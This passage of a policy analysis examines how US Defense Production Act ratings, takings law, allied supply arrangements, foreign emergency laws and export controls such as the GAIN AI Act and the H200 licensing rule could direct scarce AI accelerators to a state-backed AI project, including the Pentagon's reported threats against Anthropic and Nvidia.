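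The shield covers only harm caused by complying with the government's order. In the previous section's example, the lab lost a third of its deliveries instead of a fifth because the supplier protected a hyperscaler. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, requires a seller in this position to divide its remaining supply among customers in a "fair and reasonable" way. The lab could argue that the supplier's choice, not the government's order, caused its extra loss. The case would be difficult because the hyperscaler's contract might promise it first call on supply, and the lab would need the supplier's delivery records to prove that it had lost more than other customers.

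A lab that had paid in advance and then canceled could probably still recover its deposit, since a refund is neither damages nor a penalty. But during a shortage, the lab would not be able to use that money to buy chips from anyone else.

The lab's other possible claim is against the government, under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The closest precedent, *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), is bad for the lab. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate for 1918. Omnia, which had a contract to buy some of that plate below the market price, sued for its lost profit. The Supreme Court accepted that the contract was property but held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract. The requisition had only made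 the contract impossible to perform, so the government owed Omnia nothing.

A lab with an unfilled order for accelerators would be in almost the same position. Courts still follow *Omnia*, even when the government takes over a whole line of business. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress moved airport security screening from private companies to a federal agency. One of those companies, Huntleigh, sued over its lost airline contracts, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2008.

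The result can change when the government takes something that the customer already holds. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government had claimed all the electric power that a company at Niagara Falls could generate, including power from water that a paper mill had a right to use under a lease. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the mill's own right and had to pay for it. A lab that already owned racks in Nvidia's warehouse, or that leased a data center and owned the machines inside, could make a similar argument. The table shows how these rules would probably apply.

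| The lab's hold on the chips | Could a rating reach them? | Claim for compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered but unfinished | Yes | Weak |
| Finished and waiting to ship | Yes, if the supplier still owns them | Weak, unless the lab already owns them |
| Rented from a cloud company | Probably, through an order for computing time | Weak for a service contract, stronger for a lease |
| Owned and running in the lab's data center | Probably not, if the lab doesn't rent them out | Strong |

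A lab that rents most of its computing power is therefore more exposed than one that owns its machines. Owning them costs far more upfront and would not protect chips the lab is still waiting for.

### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon has threatened to use the act against a frontier lab, though not over chips. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and its Pentagon contract included those restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the act unless the company agreed to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

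Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in an analysis published the next day that the legal answer depends on what the government demands. A demand for priority access to the same Claude that everyone else buys would be well within the act. A demand for Claude without the contractual restrictions would be a closer case. The government could describe it as the same model on different terms and point out that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that it does not sell that version to anyone. The regulation also lets a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

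Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training would be the hardest demand to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Federal agencies claim they can make companies accept orders for things they do not ordinarily supply. Baker doubts this, because Congress would have needed to write that power clearly into the law. Courts would also be skeptical of a demand so far from ordinary purchasing, because the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires agencies to have clear authority for very large claims of power. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training decisions count as a form of expression.

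This analysis mostly favors the government when the order is for chips. A Vera Rubin rack is a standard product that Nvidia sells to many customers on known terms, so an order for one raises none of the difficulties of an order for an altered Claude. Those difficulties would return if the project wanted something unusual, such as TPUs that Google had never sold outside its own cloud or chips with custom security features. They would also return if the project needed a lab's cooperation as well as its chips. A government could perhaps get 100,000 accelerators that a lab had been counting on, but its legal case would be much weaker if it ordered the lab to use them to train a model against the lab's wishes.

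Rozenshtein also argued that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change Anthropic's behavior. A company that received a formal order would probably comply under protest and, within days, ask a judge to block it, but most disputes might never reach court.

### The reported plan to pressure Nvidia

A second episode involved Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. On 26 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, had considered using the act to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The aim was reportedly to put pressure on Nvidia's board, not to increase supply. A Pentagon official denied that the discussions took place and said that Hegseth, Feinberg and the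 under secretary had made no such proposal. The public evidence consists of these two conflicting accounts, both from unnamed sources.

The act gives the president no power over who runs a private company. But an administration official told the Washington Post that the government could use the act to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military work. A rated order for ordinary accelerators would cost Nvidia little, because a rating does not lower the price. To hurt Nvidia's profits, the government would have to use the allocation power or order specialized hardware, which Nvidia could refuse if it did not normally supply it. Still, Nvidia's board would have to consider months of litigation with the company's largest regulator and the effect on its other customers.

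The same pressure could lead Nvidia to serve a state-backed project first without any rating. Private labs would see later delivery dates and might never learn why. Nvidia would have less legal protection than with a rating, because the liability shield refers to compliance with rules, regulations and orders. It might still have a defense, since in the 1970s a federal appeals court protected an aircraft maker that had put military work first at the government's informal request, but a careful lawyer would ask for a written rating.

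### What H.R. 7688 would change

The U.S. House bill to renew the act, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), would restrict the president's discretion, though how much depends on the unresolved question about subsection (b). The bill would require the use of Title I to be "necessary" for national defense, whereas current law accepts "necessary or appropriate". It would also add a condition to the two findings, allowing the president to use the powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

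The Congressional Research Service expects that condition to apply to all of Title I. But the bill places it inside subsection (b), after the words about controlling general distribution. If those words limit the findings, they should limit the new condition too, and the Pentagon could keep rating ordinary orders in peacetime. The broader interpretation would make hundreds of thousands of routine military ratings a year depend on an emergency, which the committee seems unlikely to have intended.

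Even the broader interpretation might not protect private labs for long. Presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority, and have often done so for economic and foreign policy reasons. A president who believed the United States was losing an AI race could declare one for that reason. The bill's time limit might matter more. Control of general distribution could last no more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president told Congress it was essential. Nvidia expects its shortage to last at least until January 2028, so an allotment program that began in early 2027 could run for most of that period but would have to end by the middle of 2028.

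The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order tenfold, to $100,000. It would let the heads of agencies that hold Title I powers, in consultation with the interagency Defense Production Act Committee, waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies. If accelerators met the bill's definition of critical technologies, the Commerce Department might waive some of the procedural rules that now protect private buyers, including the requirement that it write a plan before an allocation.

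The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. As of August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. In *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), the House bill's sponsor, Ohio Republican Warren Davidson, also proposed adding its text to the annual defense bill.

### The 11 December deadline

Section 2004 of the stopgap spending law extended the act's expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and the president signed it on 2 September (Smith, 2026, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). On 23 November Congress had still not settled full-year spending (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Another short extension seems more likely than a full rewrite in the few days left.

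Past practice also suggests that Congress will renew the act. Congress has reauthorized parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In the past 40 years, Congress has let them lapse at least twice, for about ten months from October 1990 and for several weeks in late 2025.

The liability shield has no expiry date, so it should still protect suppliers that complied with orders while the act was in force. The Pentagon would also keep some power to demand priority. The Selective Service Act of 1948 requires companies to give precedence to certain orders for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, and it lets the president take over the plant of a company that refuses. This might cover a supercomputer for weapons simulation, but probably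 not accelerators for a general-purpose model that civilian agencies would share.

A more immediate obstacle is that the stopgap law bars agencies from using its money to start projects that had no funding in fiscal year 2026, and bars the Pentagon from using it to buy newly introduced items. Until Congress passes full-year spending or makes an exception, a new state-backed AI project could have legal priority for chips but no money to buy them.

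## Chip factories abroad and coordination among allies

Even with money and a valid rating, a state-backed project would depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, where American ratings have no legal force. The government could still get chips that Nvidia would otherwise have delivered to other customers, since that requires only Nvidia's compliance. But it would need help from abroad to get TSMC or SK Hynix to make more for Nvidia than Nvidia has already booked.

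### Where American law stops

The company that receives a rated order is responsible for filling it. Nvidia is an American company, so it probably could not refuse an order on the grounds that the chips were still in a packaging plant in Taiwan. It would have to send the government the next ones it received, and its other customers would wait. This would barely affect TSMC, which would still be making the same wafers for Nvidia at the same price.

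Nvidia would also have to put the rating on its orders to suppliers, but a supplier abroad may treat a rated order like any other. TSMC could move the order forward, leave it in its place or charge extra for speed. GAO describes allocation orders as controlling distribution in the US commercial market, so the government could not use one to reserve a packaging line in Taiwan.

Foreign suppliers do have American subsidiaries, and a rating binds those for what they make or sell in the United States.

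| Supplier | What a rating could reach | What the government would have to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Deliveries to all its customers | Nothing |
| TSMC | Wafers made in Arizona | Wafers and packaging from Taiwan |
| SK Hynix | No HBM yet (it plans to open an Indiana plant in 2028) | HBM from South Korea |
| Samsung | Processors made in Texas | HBM from South Korea |
| ASML | Light sources and parts made in California and Connecticut | Finished machines from the Netherlands |

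A government lawyer might try to extend this reach by sending a rated order for HBM to SK Hynix's American sales company. If that company normally sold HBM, it would have to accept the order, but it could only pass it to its parent in South Korea, which has no duty to obey. The sales company could then truthfully answer that its earliest delivery date was a year away.

Priority at ASML would mainly help factories that open later, because chips delivered in 2027 will come from machines already in place or on their way.

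### Pressure without a legal duty

The United States has pressed foreign chipmakers for information before. In September 2021, during a shortage that had stopped production at car plants, the Commerce Department asked chip companies to voluntarily report their inventories and biggest customers. Secretary Gina Raimondo warned of compulsory measures if they refused, and officials considered using the Defense Production Act. TSMC and Samsung responded but withheld information about individual customers.

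Earlier that year the American, German and Japanese governments had asked Taiwan to help their carmakers. Taiwan's economy minister spoke to TSMC, which offered to put car chips first if it could increase production. It then raised output of microcontrollers, the small chips that carmakers lacked most, well above the 2020 level. Diplomacy worked, but the chips were cheap and came from older production lines. TSMC has far less room to do the same with 3nm wafers, which almost every customer wants.

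TSMC already has to choose between customers. On its July 2026 earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), Wei said the company was working with customers to divide wafers among ordinary processors, GPUs and other AI chips. An informal request from Washington could influence that decision, as it could at Nvidia.

The United States has considerable leverage over TSMC, because most of the company's revenue comes from North American customers and tariffs on chips would hurt it. But TSMC has leverage too. It is the only foundry that could make Vera Rubin for a government's own AI project, so a government that punished TSMC would be hurting its own supplier. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that, according to supply chain sources, the company asserted its bargaining power more openly on its October earnings call.

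### What the Arizona plants can make

TSMC's Arizona site is where a rating could do most to compel production of Nvidia's processors. Its first factory has made chips in high volume since late 2024 on N4, a 4nm-class process, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Its yield, the share of chips that work, is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the factory in 2026, and AMD has validated server processors there. In July the factory produced some of its first GB300 chips, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

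TSMC's first Arizona factory cannot make the 3nm parts of Vera Rubin, which must wait for the second. The start of volume production there in 2027 will not immediately put Vera Rubin racks in a data center, because once the equipment is in place, TSMC has to get the line working consistently and customers have to qualify their own designs on it. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the third factory is due to receive its equipment in September 2027 and that TSMC was preparing the site of the fourth in July. TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory on 4 December 2026, with no production date.

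An order for 100,000 GB300s would take up about a week of the first factory's planned production. Each GPU contains two large processor dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. If a wafer yields about 40 good dies, the order needs about 5,000 wafers, and TSMC's original plan for the factory, announced in 2020, was 20,000 wafers a month. Customers had reportedly booked all four of the first Arizona factories by March, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026), so the order would still take capacity from someone else, possibly Apple, AMD or Nvidia's own commercial customers.

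The dies would then leave the country for packaging. In July they were still being flown to Taiwan (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). TSMC started early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 but has given no opening date. It also signed a 10-year agreement with Amkor to expand packaging in the state (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). When Amkor broke ground on its own Arizona plant in October 2025, it expected production to begin in early 2028. A rating could therefore force TSMC to make the dies in a week, but they would still join a long queue for packaging in Taiwan.

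Intel packages chips in New Mexico with a technology called EMIB, and a rating would bind Intel there. Wei welcomed a newer version of EMIB when asked about it, saying it could relieve some of the load on TSMC. But engineers would have to redesign and test the package before a processor designed for CoWoS could move to another company's line.

TSMC's Arizona site will matter more by the end of the decade. The company expects the site to hold about 30 percent of its capacity for 2nm and newer processes once it completes the factories it has announced. It has six wafer factories and two packaging plants under way there, and in July it announced several more. According to 张, TSMC is also building 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six elsewhere.

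### The Pentagon's security-of-supply arrangements

The Pentagon's priority ratings have limited force abroad, so it uses security-of-supply arrangements, under which each government may ask the other's companies for priority. It lists 18 partners, up from eight in August 2021. They include South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan. Canada has a separate memorandum with the Commerce Department that works in much the same way.

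The arrangements are non-binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021). Some partner countries have a code of conduct that companies may join, which commits them to make every reasonable effort to help. The published list of partner countries also has no legal effect. When Commerce added Spain in 2015, it called the listing "purely informational", in a notice quoted in Visual Compliance's *Update to list of countries* (2015).

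Under the Estonian arrangement, as the Department of War describes it, the United States offers assurances under DPAS, while Estonian companies promise only voluntary effort. If Commerce authorizes a rating for an Estonian order, the American supplier must comply with it. The Research Service noted the risk that a foreign company could benefit from priority in the United States and then fail to reciprocate in an emergency. It suggested that Congress could let the government suspend an arrangement if that happened.

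The Pentagon lists no code of conduct for South Korea. To speed up an order for HBM, it would therefore ask the South Korean defense ministry to ask SK Hynix for priority, and SK Hynix could refuse. The request would also have to support a Pentagon contract or order, so if the Energy Department ran the AI project, it would probably need the Pentagon to buy the chips for it or accept the project as a military program.

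These arrangements also seem a poor fit for a purchase of this size. The International Trade Administration, a Commerce agency, describes the Danish arrangement as a way to resolve unanticipated supply disruptions. A partner government could fairly point out that a shortage known about for years doesn't fit that description, and neither does a plan to buy 100,000 accelerators during it.

In a wider count, the Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, found that the United States had supply agreements with 28 countries. The agreements differed in scope, enforceability and how much each side owed the other. Any arrangement with Taiwan would have to go through the unofficial offices that the two governments use in place of embassies. That obstacle is mostly diplomatic, since the promises would be non-binding anyway.

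### Priority-rated orders in the EU Chips Act

The European Union has a power similar to a DPA rating, but it is much harder to invoke. Under the Chips Act of 2023, the Commission can issue priority-rated orders only after the Council, which represents the member governments, has declared a semiconductor crisis. A crisis exists only when serious disruption has caused significant shortages that prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products in critical sectors, with serious harm to society, the economy or security. The declaration lasts up to a year, and the Council can extend it.

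The Commission may then order a chip factory to prioritize a product, at a fair and reasonable price, for sectors such as health, energy, defense and digital infrastructure. The power covers plants with the status of "integrated production facility" or "open EU foundry" under the act, and companies that accepted the obligation when they took public money. A factory is not liable for contracts it has to break to comply. It can ask the Commission to reconsider if it lacks the capacity or if the order would cause particular hardship.

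A company that disobeys faces a penalty of up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover for every working day of delay. For a company with annual sales of €15 billion, the maximum is about €600,000 a day, far more than the DPA's $10,000 fine.

The act also covers conflicts with US priority orders. A chip company in the EU that receives a priority order from a foreign government must tell the Commission. If that order would significantly affect Europe's critical sectors, the Commission may require the company to prioritize European orders as well. A company with factories in both the EU and the United States could then have two governments demanding the same chips, and the act leaves the governments to resolve the conflict.

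Europe couldn't use this power to get many accelerators. TSMC's joint factory in Dresden, for example, will use older processes to make chips for cars. A government would also struggle to prove a crisis if it merely wanted more computing power than it could buy on the market. In autumn 2025 the Commission consulted on a revision, usually called Chips Act 2.0, so the conditions may change.

### Emergency powers in the countries that make the chips

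On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law, to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The minister suspended the order in November. Dutch law gave the minister power over the company but not over its plant in China, and an American official who tried to command TSMC Arizona would have a similar problem.

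South Korea's Price Stabilization Act lets the government direct the production, shipment and export of a scarce product for up to five months. Officials used it for masks in 2020 and for urea solution, which diesel trucks need, in 2021. With memory prices so high, they could perhaps justify using it for HBM, but they would more likely use it to supply South Korean buyers than an American project.

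Japan's government can order companies to produce or ship goods that matter to the national economy, under a law passed after the 1973 oil shock. It used that law in 2020 to buy masks for Hokkaido. For chips, it relies more on subsidies. TSMC's factory in Kumamoto received public money on condition that it produce for at least ten years and increase output when supply is tight. TSMC plans to make 3nm chips in Japan too, so similar conditions could one day apply to AI chips.

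Taiwan's government has its strongest powers after the president orders mobilization for a war or a comparable emergency, when it can requisition goods and direct production. In ordinary times, it licenses exports of strategic goods, so it has more power to stop chips from leaving than to decide who receives them first.

Lawmakers wrote all these powers for emergencies at home. A minister who used them to serve a foreign government's AI project would have to show that the project met a domestic need, and a company that lost customers as a result would have good reason to sue.

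### Pax Silica and other coalitions

Pax Silica is the American-led coalition that comes closest to covering the whole supply chain. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to coordinate supplies for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration with the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the first meeting without signing. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

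The founding declaration is a political statement in which the signatories agreed to reduce risky dependencies, protect sensitive technology and look for joint projects. It set no quantities and gave no member a right to another's chips, so the United States could not cite it to demand HBM from South Korea. It gives officials a forum to negotiate firmer commitments.

Earlier groups did not go much further. The United States, Japan, South Korea and 11 other countries negotiated a supply chain agreement that took effect in 2024. The agreement created a crisis network through which members can ask each other for help, but Taiwan is not a member. In 2022 the United States proposed a group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, often called Chip 4, which mostly discussed early warning of shortages.

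### What a joint project would need

Suppose the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands ran one frontier AI project together. Each would have to make the project's orders binding on its own companies, with the same delivery schedule, because a shortage of any one component would limit how many accelerators could be finished. If Taiwan finished processors for 100,000 accelerators on time but South Korea supplied only 600,000 of the 800,000 HBM stacks they needed, the project would get 75,000 accelerators. The remaining processors would sit in storage while private labs that could have used them waited.

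One office would have to check all chip requests before they went to suppliers. Every member and contractor would have a reason to ask for more than it needed, as TSMC's customers already do. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that each customer tells the truth about its demand, but that when "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth." A joint project could inspect its members' data centers, as TSMC inspects its customers'.

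The members would also have to agree on whose orders to delay. If Nvidia alone decided, it might protect its largest American customers and delay a cloud company in Seoul. Cutting every unrated customer's deliveries by the same percentage would be fairer to the smaller members, though Nvidia would have to show them its order book so they could check that the cuts were equal.

#### Dividing the chips

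Dividing the chips by how much each member pays is the most obvious rule, but it gives few to the countries whose factories do most of the manufacturing. The table divides 500,000 accelerators among the five members under two possible rules. The funding shares are hypothetical.

| Member | Share of funding | Divided by funding | Half by funding, half equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 350,000 | 225,000 |
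| Japan | 12% | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| South Korea | 8% | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Taiwan | 6% | 30,000 | 65,000 |
| Netherlands | 4% | 20,000 | 60,000 |

Taiwan gets more than twice as many chips under the mixed rule, while the United States gives up 125,000. The American government might accept that if it had no other way to get priority in Taiwan. But if it could already take what it needed from Nvidia's deliveries, it would have much less reason to agree.

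Splitting up the hardware would also weaken the project, since training a frontier model takes a large number of accelerators working together. The members could instead keep the machines at one or two sites and divide the computing time. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing program, already gives the Union a share of time on each machine in proportion to its contribution to the purchase price. A joint AI project would also have to decide who may use the finished model, which could matter more to a small member than a few weeks of computing time.

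After the 1973 oil shock, the governments that founded the International Energy Agency signed a treaty with a formula for sharing oil if supplies fell by 7 percent. Each country had to hold reserves and restrain demand before it could receive oil from the others. In its first 50 years, the agency released oil from reserves several times but never used the sharing formula. Chips would be harder to share this way because stockpiled accelerators lose value with every new generation.

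#### Compensating the hosts

A host country would lose more from broken promises to other customers than from the price of the chips, which the project would pay in full. If TSMC in Taiwan delayed AMD's wafers because of a non-binding American request, it could not count on the DPA's liability shield. Taiwan would need its own law to protect the company, or the project would have to promise to cover any damages it owed. Wei lists customer trust, along with technology and manufacturing, as one of the three foundations of TSMC's business, and payment would not easily replace that trust.

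The project could also pay for new capacity. The DPA has a separate title for this, but it covers few foreign companies. The 2024 defense act extended it to agreements for critical materials with companies in Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, according to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. None of those countries makes leading AI chips or HBM in large quantities.

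### Why a host might refuse

Taiwan's government sees its chip industry as a reason for other countries to care about the island's safety. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the advanced chips that America needs. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, answered that Taiwan had made no such commitment and would not agree to one. A shared queue might be easier to accept because the factories would stay where they are. But it would give a committee part of the say over who gets Taiwan's chips, and the United States would have the most money and probably the most votes on that committee.

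South Korea is more vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory factories in China, and China could restrict those factories if the companies' HBM went first to a project it regarded as military. China showed in the Nexperia dispute that it can act quickly.

South Korea also buys AI chips. In October 2025 its government and several of its largest companies announced plans to obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs. If an American priority rating delayed some of those deliveries, South Korean customers could be left waiting for GPUs while the project used memory made in South Korea. The South Korean government would probably want written protection for its own order before asking SK Hynix to put another buyer's order first.

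## Export licences as a way to keep chips for domestic buyers

Export licensing gives the US government power over foreign-made chips, which a priority rating does not. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers advanced chips that foundries abroad make with American technology. If the Commerce Department refuses a license for a sale to a Chinese cloud company, Nvidia may not ship the chips there, even directly from Taiwan. During a shortage, some other customer will want them, so the refusal works as a form of rationing. But it does not require TSMC to make any chips or Nvidia to sell to a particular customer instead.

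### Who gets the chips after a refusal

Suppose again that a production line makes 500,000 accelerators in six months. Buyers in restricted countries have ordered 100,000, and private domestic buyers have ordered the other 400,000 and would buy more. The government can refuse the foreign sales, place a rated order for 100,000, or do both. In the table, a rated order is assumed to cut deliveries to all other customers by the same percentage.

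| Government action | State-backed project | Private buyers at home | Buyers in restricted countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Refuses the export licenses | 0 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Places a rated order | 100,000 | 320,000 | 80,000 |
| Does both | 100,000 | 400,000 | 0 |

Refusing export licences does not by itself get the project any chips, because Nvidia can sell them to any other domestic lab or hyperscaler. If the project's orders also have a priority rating, the project can take the chips that foreign buyers would have received. Private domestic buyers then keep what they had ordered, while foreign buyers get nothing. This might appeal to a government that wants to avoid a fight with its own AI industry.

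To steer the chips to its project, a state also needs a claim on them, through a rating or a purchase contract. It could try bargaining, for example by approving a sale to China only if Nvidia supplied the project first, though no such deal is publicly known. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs these licenses, bases controls on national security and foreign policy, so a condition that merely favored one American buyer would be hard to justify. Nvidia would still struggle to challenge such a condition in court, because the act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the usual rules for suing an agency.

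### What a seller would certify under the GAIN AI Act

The best-known attempt to put American buyers first is the GAIN AI Act, short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, submitted it in 2025 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The text in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would make a company that wanted to sell advanced chips to certain countries go through these steps:

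1. When it decides to make the sale, it publishes a notice with the price and quantity.
2. It gives American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms.
3. It gives those buyers preference over the foreign customer. Together, these three steps make up the right of first refusal.
4. It certifies that it has no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one.
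5. It certifies that it cannot foresee the export causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American buyers.
6. It certifies that it is not offering foreign buyers a better price or better terms than Americans get.

Commerce would have to deny any application without the certification. If Nvidia wanted to sell 20,000 chips to a Chinese company, for instance, a startup could claim 500 of them and a university 50. Nvidia could then apply to export the other 19,450, but only if it could also make the three promises about backlog, capacity and terms.

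In a shortage, those promises matter more than the right of first refusal, because a seller with American customers already waiting might be unable to certify. Whether it can depends largely on the meaning of "backlog". The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) counts any purchase order, contract or formal request that the seller cannot fill within "commercially standard production and delivery lead times". If every customer waits a year for an accelerator, Nvidia could argue that a year is the standard lead time and that there is no backlog.

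The House bill requires a seller to look 12 months ahead and take into account what it has told investors. Nvidia has forecast a shortage until at least January 2028, so it would struggle to say that it could not foresee a backlog.

A state-backed project could use this clause to block covered exports of comparable chips by sending Nvidia a formal order for more chips than the company could deliver on a normal schedule, which would create a backlog. The project still would not be first in line for the chips this freed. Under the House bill, no federal official may "allocate, prioritize, or otherwise select" one American buyer over another when several exercise the right of first refusal. The Senate amendment has no such ban and directs Commerce to write procedures for handling competing requests. Commerce might have been able to use those procedures to favor national projects.

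### Which countries the two texts cover

Both texts cover China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, about two dozen in total. The Senate amendment adds any country that the director of national intelligence judges to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. Djibouti, where China has a naval base, is a likely example. The amendment also requires an ordinary license for exports to most other countries, except those on three Commerce Department lists of partners.

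The House bill uses the Commerce Department's country lists and names Macau and Hong Kong separately. It doesn't cover countries merely for hosting a base, but it can cover a company's facilities abroad because of where the company is headquartered. It would cover a data center in Malaysia owned by a company headquartered in Beijing, for example, whereas the Senate's certification depends on the country the chips go to.

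The House bill would also have made some exports easier. "Trusted" American companies could have sent chips to data centers outside the countries of concern without the licenses that Commerce otherwise requires, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. They could have put just under half of their computing power abroad. A bill whose stated purpose was to give Americans priority might therefore have increased chip exports, though American companies would still have operated the chips.

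### What happened to the bill

On 9 October 2025, the Senate passed a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act. The House version had nothing similar. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had already urged Republican senators to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Congress left it out of the final defense act that December.

Moolenaar's House bill and a separate Senate bill from Banks have made little visible progress. LegisLetter's *H.R. 5885* records only the House bill's referral to the Foreign Affairs Committee on 31 October 2025. LegisTrack's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* lists the Senate bill, S. 3150, as still in committee. In January 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee instead approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block large chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. That bill mainly concerns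 stopping a sale rather than who buys the chips afterward.

In the same month, the Commerce Department adopted several of the GAIN AI Act's tests in its own rules for one class of chips. Those rules are the closest thing to a successor to the Act.

### The January 2026 terms for H200 sales

Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department presumed it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200, an accelerator from the generation before Blackwell, to China. It now considers applications case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the regulation that made this change, caps the volume of exports and requires a certification about domestic supply.

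The cap limits total exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the chip first went on sale. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers in that time, it could send up to 500,000 to China, or a third of the combined total. The number allowed will hardly rise, because most American buyers have moved to newer models.

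For the certification, the seller must show that exports will not delay any existing or new American order for *any* of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". It must also show that the exports will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The certification is in one way stricter than the GAIN AI Act's backlog test, which covers only the same chip or comparable ones. Under the certification, a delayed Vera Rubin order would count against an H200 export.

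However, American buyers get no notice of a planned sale and no right to step in, so they have to rely on Commerce to check the seller's evidence. Commerce has evidently not treated the general shortage as a reason to refuse a licence, since it let Nvidia ship H200s to China in the summer of 2026. The reference to normal lead times may explain how it could allow those exports despite the shortage.

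The US government also takes a share of the money from these sales. An American laboratory must test the chips before export, so those made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a parallel proclamation that puts a 25 percent import duty on such chips when they don't help build up the American technology supply chain. The duty makes a sale to China less profitable than the same sale at home, but it also gives the government a financial reason to approve exports.

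### Quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

A year earlier, in January 2025, the Biden administration had issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced chips almost everywhere and was meant to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Eighteen close partners could buy without a limit, countries under an arms embargo could expect a refusal, and every other country got a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027.

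TPP is Commerce's measure of a chip's computing power, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the quota was about 50,000 H100s per country over three years. Small orders didn't count toward the quota, and a country could double its quota through an agreement with Washington. American cloud companies could get a general authorization exempting them from the quota if they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one quota country.

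The 50 percent condition governed where the authorized cloud companies installed their computing power. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, misdescribes it as a share of chip companies' production to be kept for domestic users. The rule never gave American buyers first claim on chips. If a country wanted 80,000 H100s and could have only 50,000, the other 30,000 might have gone to a customer in Tokyo or London.

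The quotas were never tested in practice, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce said it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally remove most of the text until November 2026.

### The November 2026 rule

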